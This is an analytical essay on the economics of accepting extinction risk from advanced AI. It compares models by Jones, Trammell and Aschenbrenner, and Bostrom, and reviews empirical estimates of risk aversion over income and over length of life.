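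The Australian Treasury lecture gives several reasons to expect underspending. A country that makes the world safer pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who can't vote or pay. A successful policy is also hard to notice, because nothing happens. None of these problems goes away as countries get richer. A comment on an earlier draft of the paper, posted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, adds that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they consume. Growth would then fund a more expensive arms race.

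Trammell himself raised a further doubt in an interview with Epoch AI. He said that new products, if they were good enough, could make richer people less willing to give up consumption for safety. His examples were immortality pills and wires to the head that produce overwhelming joy. He thinks this effect has usually been the weaker one, and points to medicine, on which societies have tended to spend a larger share of their income as they grew richer. But AI could change that by inventing products like the ones he describes.

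The hazard function is open to doubt too. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is condensed in *Summary*, objected that an earlier version made risk depend on consumption, although new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard rate depend on technology, and they think this answers him. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* criticized the earlier formula for having little empirical support, and the new one still has little. Nobody has measured α or β, and survival is possible in the model only if β is larger than α.

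Even if governments behaved as well as the planner, the model would not support leaving AI unregulated. Much of the benefit of growth comes from reaching the point when a rich society strictly regulates dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their results are not an argument against regulating how people use such technology.

### When speed itself adds danger

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on how fast technology is advancing:

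δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed affects danger. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the transition risk of each new technology by 2^(ζ−1). This doubles the risk when ζ = 2, leaves it unchanged when ζ = 1, and reduces it by about 30% when ζ = 0.5. Jones's build-or-never model corresponds to ζ = 1, because the launch carries the same risk whenever it happens.

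With a good policy response, faster development lowers risk in more cases, because the planner spends more on safety when technology advances faster. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, the limit is 5 for γ = 1.5, 3 for γ = 2 and 2 for γ = 3. Higher curvature (γ) lowers the limit because each further cut in consumption hurts more, so the planner responds less to the extra danger.

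These generous limits are poor guidance for decisions about AI today because the limit is 1 until safety spending begins, which in the simulation is another 25 years away. The formula also assumes that a single sacrifice protects against many experiments. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory needs separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is not a thorough study of transition risk.

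Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a later version that the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from this version quoted by 2PM, they allow for danger rising more than proportionally with speed. There is then a safest speed, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists. Faster growth raises both consumption and safety up to that speed, so there is no dilemma until growth exceeds it.

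An invented example shows how the safest speed depends on the two kinds of risk. Suppose that ζ = 2 and that, at today's speed, each year of progress brings a state risk of 0.1% and a transition risk of 0.5%, or about 5% over a decade. At r times today's speed, the same amount of progress carries a state risk of 0.1%/r and a transition risk of 0.5% × r. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at r = 0.45, so the safest speed is a little under half of today's. If the transition risk were only 0.025%, the safest speed would be twice today's. With ζ = 1, slowing down would never help, however large the transition risk.

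For AI, ζ is probably above 1. A company that releases a new model every month has less time to test each one than a company that releases one every year, and it learns from each model too late to improve the next. The value of the extra time depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan also identifies as the crucial unknown.

### How large the other risks are

AI can't remove more risk than people would face without it. The Australian Treasury lecture reports Ord's estimate that humanity has a 17% chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of that, which leaves roughly 7% from everything else, or 0.07% a year. Engineered pandemics make up about 3 of those 7 points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year, about 10% per century, comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Each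 figure is one person's judgment, and Stern chose his to help set a discount rate, so it isn't independent support for Ord's.

Natural disasters contribute almost nothing to the baseline risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on humanity's long survival and on how long other mammal species last, that natural causes carry an extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. Nearly all of the baseline risk comes from human technology, much of it not yet invented. Halting all research would avoid some of this risk, but halting AI alone would not, because biologists would go on making discoveries.

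The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides a rough check, although its forecasts were for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. In the slow-progress scenario, the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, about 30% of the total risk, which leaves about 5% for other causes. In the rapid-progress scenario, the chance was 10%, two-thirds of the total, which again leaves about 5%. These estimates for other causes are crude because they come from dividing one median by another. But if the experts had expected advanced AI to protect people from other catastrophes, the risk from other causes should have been noticeably lower in the rapid-progress scenario.

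### Whether AI makes pandemics and wars less likely

Terrorists have rarely managed to kill people with biological weapons. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a count of 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. One attack, on salad bars in Oregon in 1984, caused 751 of the injuries. People kept trying for decades, so a lack of ability probably held them back.

AI may be removing that obstacle. The lecture draws on reviews from 2024 and 2025 which argue that language models spread specialist knowledge and that AI tools for biological design make the engineering easier. These arguments are about what AI makes possible, and no attack of this kind has yet shown how large the effect is. The same tools can help scientists detect outbreaks and design vaccines, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as an example of technology that directly lowers existential risk.

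In the near term, AI-assisted biology may help attackers more than defenders. A vaccine has to pass trials, and manufacturers have to produce billions of doses, while an attacker needs to succeed only once and doesn't need anyone's approval. The advantage could later shift to defenders, because a world that monitored for new diseases everywhere and could make a vaccine within weeks would be hard to attack with any pathogen. If so, the near term is a dangerous stage of the kind Trammell and Aschenbrenner want humanity to pass through quickly. But the danger comes from AI systems well short of superintelligence, so holding back only the most advanced systems would leave most of the danger in place and might delay the best defenses. Speeding up defensive work would help at any pace of AI development.

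The case that AI would prevent wars is weaker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory may make nuclear war less likely, and a trusted AI might help rival governments verify agreements. But the Australian Treasury lecture warns that a government with superintelligence could gain so large an advantage that the usual balance between countries would break down. It quotes an analogy by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a new country of 50 million geniuses appears overnight. Amodei thinks most national security agencies would see it as the most serious threat in a century. A government that expected its rival to acquire that kind of AI might attack first. The race to build superintelligence could raise the risk of war, even if superintelligence later ended war for good.

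### When the only outcomes are survival and extinction

If AI changes only the chance that humanity survives, planners are comparing (1 − p) × V with (1 − q) × V, where p is the risk of extinction with AI, q is the risk without it, and V is the value of survival. V cancels, so planners should choose the lower risk whatever their level of risk aversion, γ. So should someone who rejects expected utility and gives extra weight to bad outcomes, provided they always prefer a higher chance of the better result. Someone who considers only the worst possible case can't choose between the two, because extinction is possible either way.

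On Ord's figures, an AI that removed every other existential risk for the coming century would be worth building if its own extinction risk were below about 7%. If it removed only half of the other risk, the limit would be 3.6%. The survey median of 5% falls between these limits, so an evaluator who expects full protection should build the AI and one who expects half should not, regardless of their risk aversion.

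The acceptable level of AI risk still depends on whose interests count, because the dangers come at different times. An AI disaster at launch would take all the remaining years of people alive today. A baseline risk of 0.07% a year would shorten their lives much less on average, since most of them would die of something else first. For someone with 40 years left, removing that risk adds an average of about 0.56 years, or 1.4% of their remaining life. If they cared only about their own lifespan, they should accept an AI risk of at most 1.4% in exchange, about a fifth of the limit for someone who cares only whether humanity survives the century.

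### Disasters short of extinction

Most wars and pandemics would leave survivors, and once there is a third possible outcome, attitudes to risk matter again. Suppose that without AI there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of a lasting setback and a 60% chance of normal life. With AI there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of success. Let normal life be worth 1, extinction 0 and the setback s, and assume for now that success is worth no more than normal life. Building AI is then better when

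0.85 > 0.60 + 0.30 × s,

or when s is below 0.83. AI raises the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and removes a 30% chance of the setback, so the setback has to be bad enough to justify the exchange.

Someone who is strongly risk-averse about the overall value of the future may prefer to hold back on AI. Suppose the setback would halve that value. A risk-neutral evaluator sets s, the value assigned to the future after the setback, at 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.75, and building AI is clearly better. An evaluator who takes the square root of every value sets s at 0.71 and still builds. One who takes the fourth root sets s at 0.84 and narrowly prefers to hold back. As risk aversion increases, evaluators value all futures with survivors nearly equally, so they focus on the chance of extinction and give AI little credit for preventing disasters that humanity would survive.

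Risk aversion over income has the opposite effect. Suppose the setback is a war that permanently halves consumption and does no other lasting harm. With a life-year worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's calibration, the values are:

| γ | Value of the setback (s) | Holding back | Building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.865 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.85 |

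The planner with γ = 1 holds back, the planner with γ = 2 is indifferent, and the planner with γ = 3 builds. A higher γ makes extra income less valuable but poverty worse, which makes insurance against ruin more valuable. A higher γ therefore favors caution when AI's main benefit is growth, but it can favor building AI when the main benefit is preventing impoverishment.

AI's advantage shrinks if it prevents only some of the setbacks. If a 15% chance of a setback remained after a successful launch, leaving a 70% chance of success, AI would be worth building only if s were below 0.67. None of the three planners would then build AI to avoid a halving of consumption. AI's advantage grows if success is better than normal life. If success were worth at least 6% more than normal life, AI would be the better choice in the original gamble even if the setback did no harm. Growth of 10% a year would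 raise the value of success by almost 6% with γ = 2, but by only about 2% with γ = 3.

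## How fast the value of extra income falls off

For an AI that brings 10% growth and nothing else, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 36% if γ = 1, but only 4.9% if γ = 2. The median and mean estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers both fall between those limits, so whether the planner would accept such an AI depends on which γ is closer to the truth. Economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from choices in which people give up income for something else, such as leisure, later consumption, insurance or physical safety.

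### Work, saving and insurance

Some of the lowest estimates of γ come from labor supply. Suppose a worker lives entirely on wages, and the hourly wage rises by 1%. An hour of work now earns 1% more, but the worker is also 1% richer, which makes each dollar worth γ% less to them. The reward for an extra hour therefore changes by (1 − γ)%. It stays the same if γ = 1 but falls by 1% if γ = 2, in which case people should work less when their pay rises.

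In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) applied this reasoning to 33 sets of published estimates of how people's work responds to wages and to unearned income. The average γ was 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. These figures are too low if people get more out of spending when they work, because that would keep them working even as extra goods became less valuable to them. Chetty used studies of job loss, disability and retirement to estimate how large this effect could be. The largest effect consistent with those studies raises the average γ to 0.97.

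He concludes that γ can't be much above 2, but his evidence doesn't rule out 2. Working hours have fallen over the past century as wages have risen, and he calculates that this decline allows a γ of up to 2. The long decline deserves extra weight because it covers a much larger rise in income than the tax changes and lottery wins behind many of the other estimates.

Saving behavior suggests a higher γ. When interest rates rise, people have a reason to consume less now and more later. In the standard formula, a rise of one percentage point increases annual consumption growth by 1/γ percentage points. A 2015 review by Tomas Havranek put the typical increase at about a third of a point, which implies a γ of 3. But people might respond weakly because they dislike uneven consumption over time, regardless of how they feel about gambles. Robert Hall argued in 1988 that the response measures people's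 willingness to shift consumption over time, and economists have disagreed about this since.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, therefore collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate the two traits. In economics journals, the average γ was 7.5. Researchers and journals tend to favor results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign, and correcting for this cut the average to 1. In finance journals, where most studies try to explain asset prices, the average fell from 45 to between 2 and 7, depending on the correction method. Researchers most often assume a value of 10 in their models, although the most common estimate is 1.

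An average risk aversion of 1 doesn't fully support logarithmic utility. Elminejad and colleagues point out that logarithmic utility would also require consumption growth to respond one for one to interest rates, and the actual response is about a third of that. Both risk aversion and the response to interest rates matter for an AI launch, because its benefits are uncertain and arrive over decades.

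Insurance choices often imply a much higher γ, but these estimates can't be applied to large gambles. Chetty cites a well-known argument by Matthew Rabin, illustrated here with a calculation. Someone with $40,000 who turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must have a γ above 36. With that γ, they would also turn down a coin flip between losing $800 and winning any amount, however large. Almost nobody is that cautious, so something other than γ must explain why people refuse the small bet.

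Fixed commitments are one possible explanation. A household that spends half its income on a mortgage and loses 10% of its income has to cut its other spending by 20%, unless it moves. An earlier Chetty paper, *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, found that such commitments make people more averse to moderate changes in income than to large ones. The income changes that matter for AI are very large and would last long enough for anyone to move, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

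Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 seem to measure the value of extra income more directly. If each doubling of income added the same number of points, the ratings would fit γ = 1, and if each doubling added half as much as the one before, they would fit γ = 2. This assumes that a step from 7 to 8 is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4, which is hard to check. Also, because the scale stops at 10, ratings could level off among the rich even if extra income were still improving their lives.

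### What people pay for safety

Jones's formula provides a sharper test because it connects γ to how much people pay to avoid dying. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year in wages for safer jobs, and this means one fewer death among them each year, the value is $10 million.

In dollars, a year of life is worth c × v(c), which equals u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u rises by 1/v percent and u′ falls by γ percent. The value of a life-year therefore rises by

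γ + 1/v(c) percent.

Economists call this number the income elasticity of the value of life. With v = 6, it is about 1.2 for γ = 1, 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3. If people's consumption doubles, the dollar value they put on a year of life should rise by a factor of 2.2 with γ = 1, 4.3 with γ = 2 and 8.5 with γ = 3.

Comparisons between people or countries mostly give elasticities of 1 or less. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) analyzed surveys from many countries that asked people what they would pay for safety, and found an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Reviews of wage studies, which compare pay in safe and dangerous jobs, generally find 0.5 to 1.0.

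Comparisons over time give higher figures. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) uses five American censuses to estimate how much more men earned in industries with higher death rates. The estimated value of life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars, which implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. The margins of error on both figures just exclude 2.2. But when Costa and Kahn accounted for jobs becoming safer, the elasticity rose to about 2, and 2.2 was well within the margin of error. These estimates aren't very precise because they rest on only five data points.

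The gap between the two kinds of comparison may come partly from workers' choice of job. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, estimated the value of life in Taiwan for every year from 1982 to 1997. That value rose fivefold while household earnings rose only 60%, which implies an elasticity between two and five. (The elasticity would be 1.6 if measured against GDP per person, which rose 2.7-fold.) But workers differ in how much they value safety, and they choose their jobs accordingly. When Hammitt and colleagues estimated a value for each worker and related it to that worker's household income and background, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They suspect that job choice also distorts Costa and Kahn's figure.

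Subtracting 1/v (one sixth) from each elasticity gives the implied γ. The table also includes two studies that Hammitt and colleagues cite, one of wages across the income distribution and one that repeated a survey in Chengdu, China.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys in richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Taiwan, 1982–1997, allowing for job choice | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |
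| Surveys in poorer countries | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wages across the income distribution | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Only the Chengdu figure supports a γ of 2 or more, and it comes from two surveys. With Costa and Kahn's range, the cutoff for 10% growth would be 10–14%, above the 2023 survey's median and below its mean.

With the lower elasticities, the planner accepts far more risk. If the elasticity is exactly 1 at every income, a life-year is always worth six years' consumption, and the utility function has to be u(c) = 6c^(1/6). Jones's planner would then accept an 80% risk of extinction for 10% growth. In the limited-run model with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner would never switch the AI off, because v never reaches 10. With an elasticity of 0.55, the discounted value of 10% growth is infinite, and any risk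 short of certain extinction is acceptable. A γ that low would also weaken the argument that growth protects humanity, because the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can secure long-run survival only if γ is above 1.

### What a mismatch shows

It would be rash to accept an 80% risk of extinction on the basis of a wage regression. Differences in one year's income between people are an imprecise measure of differences in their lifetime resources, and this noise biases the estimated elasticity towards zero. Hammitt and colleagues also note Mary Evans and Kerry Smith's theoretical result that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can vary their working hours or if they value consumption more when they work.

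The low elasticities also fail when they are applied to much poorer people. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) make this point in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* about the range from 0.4 to 0.6 that American agencies use. For people who live on $800 a year, one fiftieth of American consumption, an elasticity of 0.5 would put the value of their lives at $1.4 million each. This implies that they would pay about $1,400 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, which is nearly two years' consumption and more than they could afford.

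But a γ of 2 fails badly at low incomes too. Jones's formula for γ = 2 is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero when consumption is one seventh of the present American average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level, the formula implies that people would be better off dead, yet people that poor work hard to stay alive. Jones notes that American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption rose by the same factor, the formula gives the average American of 1870 a utility of 7 − 18, or −11. A large share of the world's population today would also be below zero. With γ = 1, utility doesn't reach zero until consumption falls to about $100 a year, which is too low to matter in practice.

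So γ = 2 can't hold at every income if death is worth zero and an American life-year is worth six years' consumption. It could still hold for people as rich as Americans are now, if the value of extra income starts to fall faster above some income. A better estimate of a single γ wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the shape of the formula.

The value of life may also change over time for reasons other than income. Costa and Kahn point out that it should rise when people can expect longer and healthier retirements. Suppose consumption doubles while the dollar value of a life-year triples, because v rises from 4 to 6. If only income has changed, γ must be about 1.4. But the same figures fit γ = 1 if income added 0.7 to v, while better health and things people couldn't buy before added the other 1.3. The first explanation makes a risky AI less attractive because more income will soon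 add little, while the second makes it more attractive because AI might improve life in the same ways again.

### Incomes beyond the evidence

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people much richer than the average American today. A planner with logarithmic utility in Jones's limited-run model expects to reach 55 times present consumption, or $2.2 million a year for every person. Some very rich people already spend that much, but we learn almost nothing about them from labor-supply and wage studies. Their lives are also an imperfect guide to a world where everyone is that rich, because they spend part of their money on status and other people's time.

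Utility functions that match for everyone in the data can differ completely at such incomes. The table compares three. The first is logarithmic throughout, and the others switch smoothly to γ = 2 at a certain level of consumption. The last two columns show the highest acceptable risk for a permanent rise in income, assuming incomes would otherwise stay constant.

| Utility function | Ceiling | Risk for 55 times present consumption | Risk for infinite income |
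|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic throughout | None | 40% | 100% |
| Logarithmic up to 10 times present consumption, then γ = 2 | 9.3 | 34% | 36% |
| Logarithmic up to present consumption, then γ = 2 | 7.0 | 14% | 14% |

No observation of people who consume less than ten times the average could distinguish the first function from the second, so no study of present behavior can show whether utility has a ceiling at all. But the case for caution depends on a ceiling close to present incomes, as in the third row, and studies of the rich could test for that.

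The average American would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Someone who spends $400,000 a year, ten times the average, should pay about $14,000 if γ stays at 1 up to that level of spending, and about $115,000 if it stays at 2. The existing evidence covers only spending well below $400,000 a year, but it tends to support the smaller figure. In the wage study across the income distribution, the elasticity fell from about 2.2 in the lowest tenth of earners to 1.2 in the highest, and Masterman and Viscusi's surveys show a similar decline from poorer to richer countries. If people in rich countries were already close to the ceiling, the elasticity should have stayed above 2.

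An evaluator who is unsure about γ shouldn't simply use a middle value. Suppose γ = 1 and γ = 2 are equally likely, and that both versions give today's life a value of 6 and agree on the value of an extra dollar today. Averaging the utilities gives a cutoff of 24% for 10% growth, compared with 10% for someone who is sure that γ = 1.5. Even a one-in-ten chance that γ = 1 roughly doubles the γ = 2 cutoff, from 4.9% to 9.7%. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) dominates the average because the possible gains are much larger under it. With infinite income, even the slightest chance of logarithmic utility makes any risk acceptable. That is a good reason to distrust averaging for incomes far beyond anything people have experienced, but the result for 10% growth is harder to dismiss.

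### Whether new goods would lift the ceiling

Philip Trammell argues that new products raise the ceiling on utility, but some of the evidence on γ already includes their effect. An American in 1870 with today's average income could have bought a bigger house, more food and several servants, and might well have chosen to work much less than people do now. Americans today keep working partly because there is so much more to buy, so changes in working hours over a century reflect both higher incomes and new goods. Using a low γ based on this evidence and also raising the ceiling counts the new goods twice. A high γ based on choices made within a few years leaves them out, because the range of goods hardly changes in that time.

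If γ = 2 and an AI brings 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%. To raise it to 16.2%, the survey mean, new goods would have to add 0.92 to everyone's yearly utility from the first day, on top of the extra income. People who already had the higher incomes would rather take a 12% risk of immediate death than live without such goods.

Few existing products would pass that test, and those that would are mostly medical. Antibiotics and anesthesia might, but probably few people would accept a one-in-eight chance of dying to keep air travel or the internet. Time also limits how much people gain from having more things, because they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy them.

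On the other hand, our inability to name such goods is only weak evidence that AI couldn't invent them. People in 1870 would have struggled to describe most of what their descendants now spend money on. AI might also change how people experience life, for instance by relieving depression or making them more capable of enjoyment, and then the length of the day and the present range of pleasures would no longer set the limit. For these reasons, a fixed ceiling at 7 is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

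Even a higher ceiling favors a risky AI only to the extent that the goods would not arrive without it. With γ = 2, the 15.6% cutoff for a singularity that raises the ceiling from 7 to 7.7 holds only if nobody could ever invent the same goods without advanced AI. The cutoff falls to 12% if ordinary research would produce them in 50 years, and to 9.5% if it would take 20.

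## Whether people are risk-averse about length of life

In Jones's model with γ = 3, extra income adds little utility, but extra years of life keep their full value because the model adds up utility year by year. If consumption stays constant, each year is worth the same amount, u, so T more years are worth u × T, however fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. Leaving discounting aside, the planner is therefore risk-neutral about length of life and judges gambles only by the average number of years they give.

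Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, showed that the standard economic models of uncertain lifetimes all assume people are risk-neutral about length of life. The philosopher John Broome had earlier called this assumption "surely implausible", as Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) point out in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*. In a survey of Americans, *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* found that about three-quarters of respondents were not risk-neutral about length of life. That figure includes both risk-averse and risk-seeking respondents. Richer households were more likely to be risk-averse.

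Bommier and Villeneuve kept expected utility but let the value of another year depend on how much good life a person has already had. They tested their model and the standard one against estimates of how much extra pay workers of different ages get for dangerous jobs. Their model fitted the estimates closely, while the standard model couldn't reproduce them. Their model also puts more weight on preventing the deaths of young people, since a risk-averse person most wants to avoid a short life. This counts against a risky AI launch, because a catastrophe would kill people of every age while ageing mostly kills the old. However, the estimates are disputed. Some studies find that the value people place on their own survival falls steeply in later life, and others find little decline.

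### What the experiments measured

Bostrom drops the assumption of neutrality in part of his paper. He adds up a person's remaining years, adjusting each one for its quality and discounting the later ones, and then values the total, x, as

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η).

With η = 0 (Bostrom writes γ for η), every year counts equally. With η = 0.26, his middle value, doubling the total number of years multiplies its value by 1.67 instead of 2. His low and high values are 0.15 and 0.35. He finds that this much risk aversion makes it best to wait only modestly longer before launching superintelligence.

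His values of η come from health economics, where researchers need to know how much patients value extra years. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having symptoms that were equally likely to come from disease A or disease B. They had to choose a treatment before learning which disease they had. One treatment gave 55 more healthy years with disease A and none with disease B. The other gave 45 years with disease A and t years with disease B. Each student named the t that made the two treatments equally attractive, and the median answer was 2.3 years.

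The experimenters then replaced the zero with the student's own answer and asked again, five more times. The median answers rose to 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. Each step has the same value to the student, because each makes up for the same loss of ten years with disease A. But the steps grow from 2.3 years to 5.3, so later years must be worth less than earlier ones. Unlike many other experiments, this method works even if people treat an even chance as more or less than 50%. On average, the students valued t years in proportion to t^0.74, which gives η = 0.26. A second group of 32 students gave similar answers about years with migraine or back pain.

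Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, used a larger and more representative sample of about 1,300 Spaniards. One group said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. A second group compared lives that differed only in the first year and ended with nine healthy years. The first group's answers best predicted the second's when the researchers valued t years in proportion to t^0.65, which corresponds to η = 0.35.

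*Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, by Craig, Rand and colleagues, found more curvature in an online survey of 5,367 people. It estimated a power of 0.415, or η = 0.585. The power was 0.403 when spans of life were described in days and 0.654 when they were described in years. The figure for years is more relevant to AI, and it nearly matches the Spanish result.

None of these estimates measures risk aversion alone. The Spanish questions involved no gambles, so Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say their curve can't reflect attitudes to risk. Someone may value later years less because they are impatient, or because they think they would already have had enough life. Bostrom discounts future years at 3% before he applies η, so he probably counts some of this impatience twice, which makes his results more cautious than the experiments justify. The larger problem is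 that none of the experiments asked about more than 55 further years of life, whereas people in Bostrom's model would live an average of 1,400 more with superintelligence.

### Mild curvature and a ceiling

Bostrom applies η to the choice of launch date but not to his build-or-never model, the source of the 97% cutoff. The extension takes one line. With 40 years on average without superintelligence, 1,400 with it and no discounting, the cutoff is

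p* = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−η).

This gives 95% for η = 0.15, 93% for η = 0.26 and 90% for η = 0.35. Even the η of 0.585 from the online survey gives 77%. Mild curvature changes little because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. With η = 0.26, a life 35 times as long is still worth 14 times as much.

In the case of income, a curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on utility. The same formula can't do this for length of life, because an η of 1 or more makes immediate death infinitely bad. Someone with those preferences would refuse any risk of death for any number of extra years, and Bleichrodt and Pinto rule out such curves because real people do take small risks. A ceiling on the value of a long life needs a different formula, and one of the models that Bommier and Villeneuve discuss provides it. At constant consumption, it values T more years as

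V(T) = 1 − e^(−κT).

Here κ (kappa) sets how quickly value approaches its ceiling of 1. If κ = 1/40, the next 40 years provide 63% of all the value that any length of life could have. If κ = 1/20, they provide 86%. When people face a constant yearly death rate m, the average of V(T) is κ/(κ + m). For κ = 1/40, this is 0.5 without superintelligence and 0.972 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.5/0.972, or 49%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

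| Average remaining life after success | Every year equal | η = 0.26 | κ = 1/40 | κ = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 17% | 11% |
| 80 years | 50% | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| 200 years | 80% | 70% | 40% | 27% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 49% | 32% |
| Forever | 100% | 100% | 50% | 33% |

A ceiling on the utility of a longer life affects the acceptable risk far more than mild curvature does, and it makes the exact length of a very long life almost irrelevant. The cutoff for immortality is only one percentage point higher than for 1,400 years. Even so, an evaluator with κ = 1/20 who expected superintelligence to stop ageing would accept a risk twice the 16.2% mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If superintelligence brought only 20 extra years, the same evaluator would reject a risk equal to the survey mean but accept one equal to the 5% median.

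The constant death rate makes these ceiling cutoffs too high for a typical adult. It implies that more than a fifth of people with an average of 40 years left will die within ten years, which makes ordinary life look much riskier than it is. A 33-year-old's lifespan is much more predictable. Suppose 33-year-olds live 40 more years on average, with a standard deviation of 12 years, so that about two-thirds die within 12 years of the average. The cutoffs for a 1,400-year life then fall to 37% for κ = 1/40 and 15% for κ = 1/20. The second is slightly below the survey mean.

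Older people would accept much more risk. With κ = 1/20, someone with nine years left should accept a risk of over 60% if the treatments arrived immediately. When every year counts equally, the cutoff is close to 100% at every age, so the 97% figure doesn't show the disagreement between young and old that a ceiling creates.

### Risk aversion or discounting

At constant quality of life, V(T) gives the same cutoffs as discounting otherwise equally valued years at 2.5% a year for κ = 1/40 and 5% a year for κ = 1/20. A risk-averse person values later years less because they add to an already long life, while an impatient person does so because they are far away. Bommier's 2006 paper uses this connection to explain discounting as a result of people's attitudes to gambles on length of life. Jones's planner is therefore not completely neutral about years, since the 1% discount rate in his main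 calculations, before he adds mortality, has the same effect as κ = 1/100.

The two explanations can still lead to different decisions about AI. Bommier (2007) found that a model with risk aversion and no impatience could match all of the standard model's predictions about behavior as long as death rates stay the same, but that the two models' predictions differ radically when death rates change. A successful superintelligence might change both death rates and the quality of life. Suppose it brings a 1,400-year life in which each year is twice as good. The doubling in quality raises the cutoff from 49% to 74% for someone who discounts at 2.5%, but by less than one percentage point for a risk-averse person with κ = 1/40. The risk-averse person's ceiling applies to the total amount of good life, and the long life already brings them close to it, so better years add little.

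Bostrom also tests an exponential curve and reports launch dates broadly similar to those from his main formula. The test is weak because he sets the curvature parameter κ at only about 0.004, or 1/250, per discounted quality-adjusted year. A successful launch in his model brings about 65 such years, far too few to approach the curve's ceiling. He chose κ to match the curvature of his main formula at 65 years, and because an exponential curve is relatively straighter over shorter spans, it is less curved than the main formula everywhere below that point.

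In a choice between building AI and never building it, with Bostrom's 3% discount rate and years that are twice as good after success, the cutoff is 72% with no risk aversion, 61% with η = 0.26 and 69% with his exponential curve. The exponential curve, which he uses to test his results, is therefore less cautious here than the η = 0.26 curve. He acknowledges that an exponential curve can be much more cautious when the discount rate is low and the gain in quality is large.

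### How the value of years continues beyond the data

Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve to their students' answers and found no significant difference in fit between it and the power curve. Their estimate converts to a κ of about 1/21.5. In the build-or-never case with constant death rates, the power curve gives a cutoff of 93% and the exponential curve gives 34%. The cutoffs differ this much because the curves nearly coincide over the 23 years that the answers cover but diverge widely over the next thousand.

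Some evidence favors the power curve over spans of several decades. Each step in the students' answers made up for losing the years between the 45th and the 55th with disease A. Those years are worth very little on the exponential curve, so the answers fit that curve only if the students treated the 50% chance of disease A, the better outcome, as about 70%. To fit the power curve, they must have treated it as about 40%. The power curve's explanation is more believable because experiments more often find that people are pessimistic about such gambles.

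Bleichrodt and Pinto describe a study of testicular cancer patients with a similar result. The median patient was indifferent between four healthy years for certain and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. If patients treated the odds as even, this fits a power of 0.76, close to the students' 0.74, whereas an exponential curve would need a κ of about 1/12 for the patients and 1/21.5 for the students. The Spanish study also found that the power curve predicted much better than the exponential, although only over ten years.

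A power curve that describes the next 50 years well could still flatten later. Suppose value follows the η = 0.26 curve for 100 more years and further years add nothing. If the alternative is 40 certain years, the cutoff is 49%. If the curve flattens after 200 years instead, the cutoff is 70%. People's choices about spans of a few decades can't show which of these is right.

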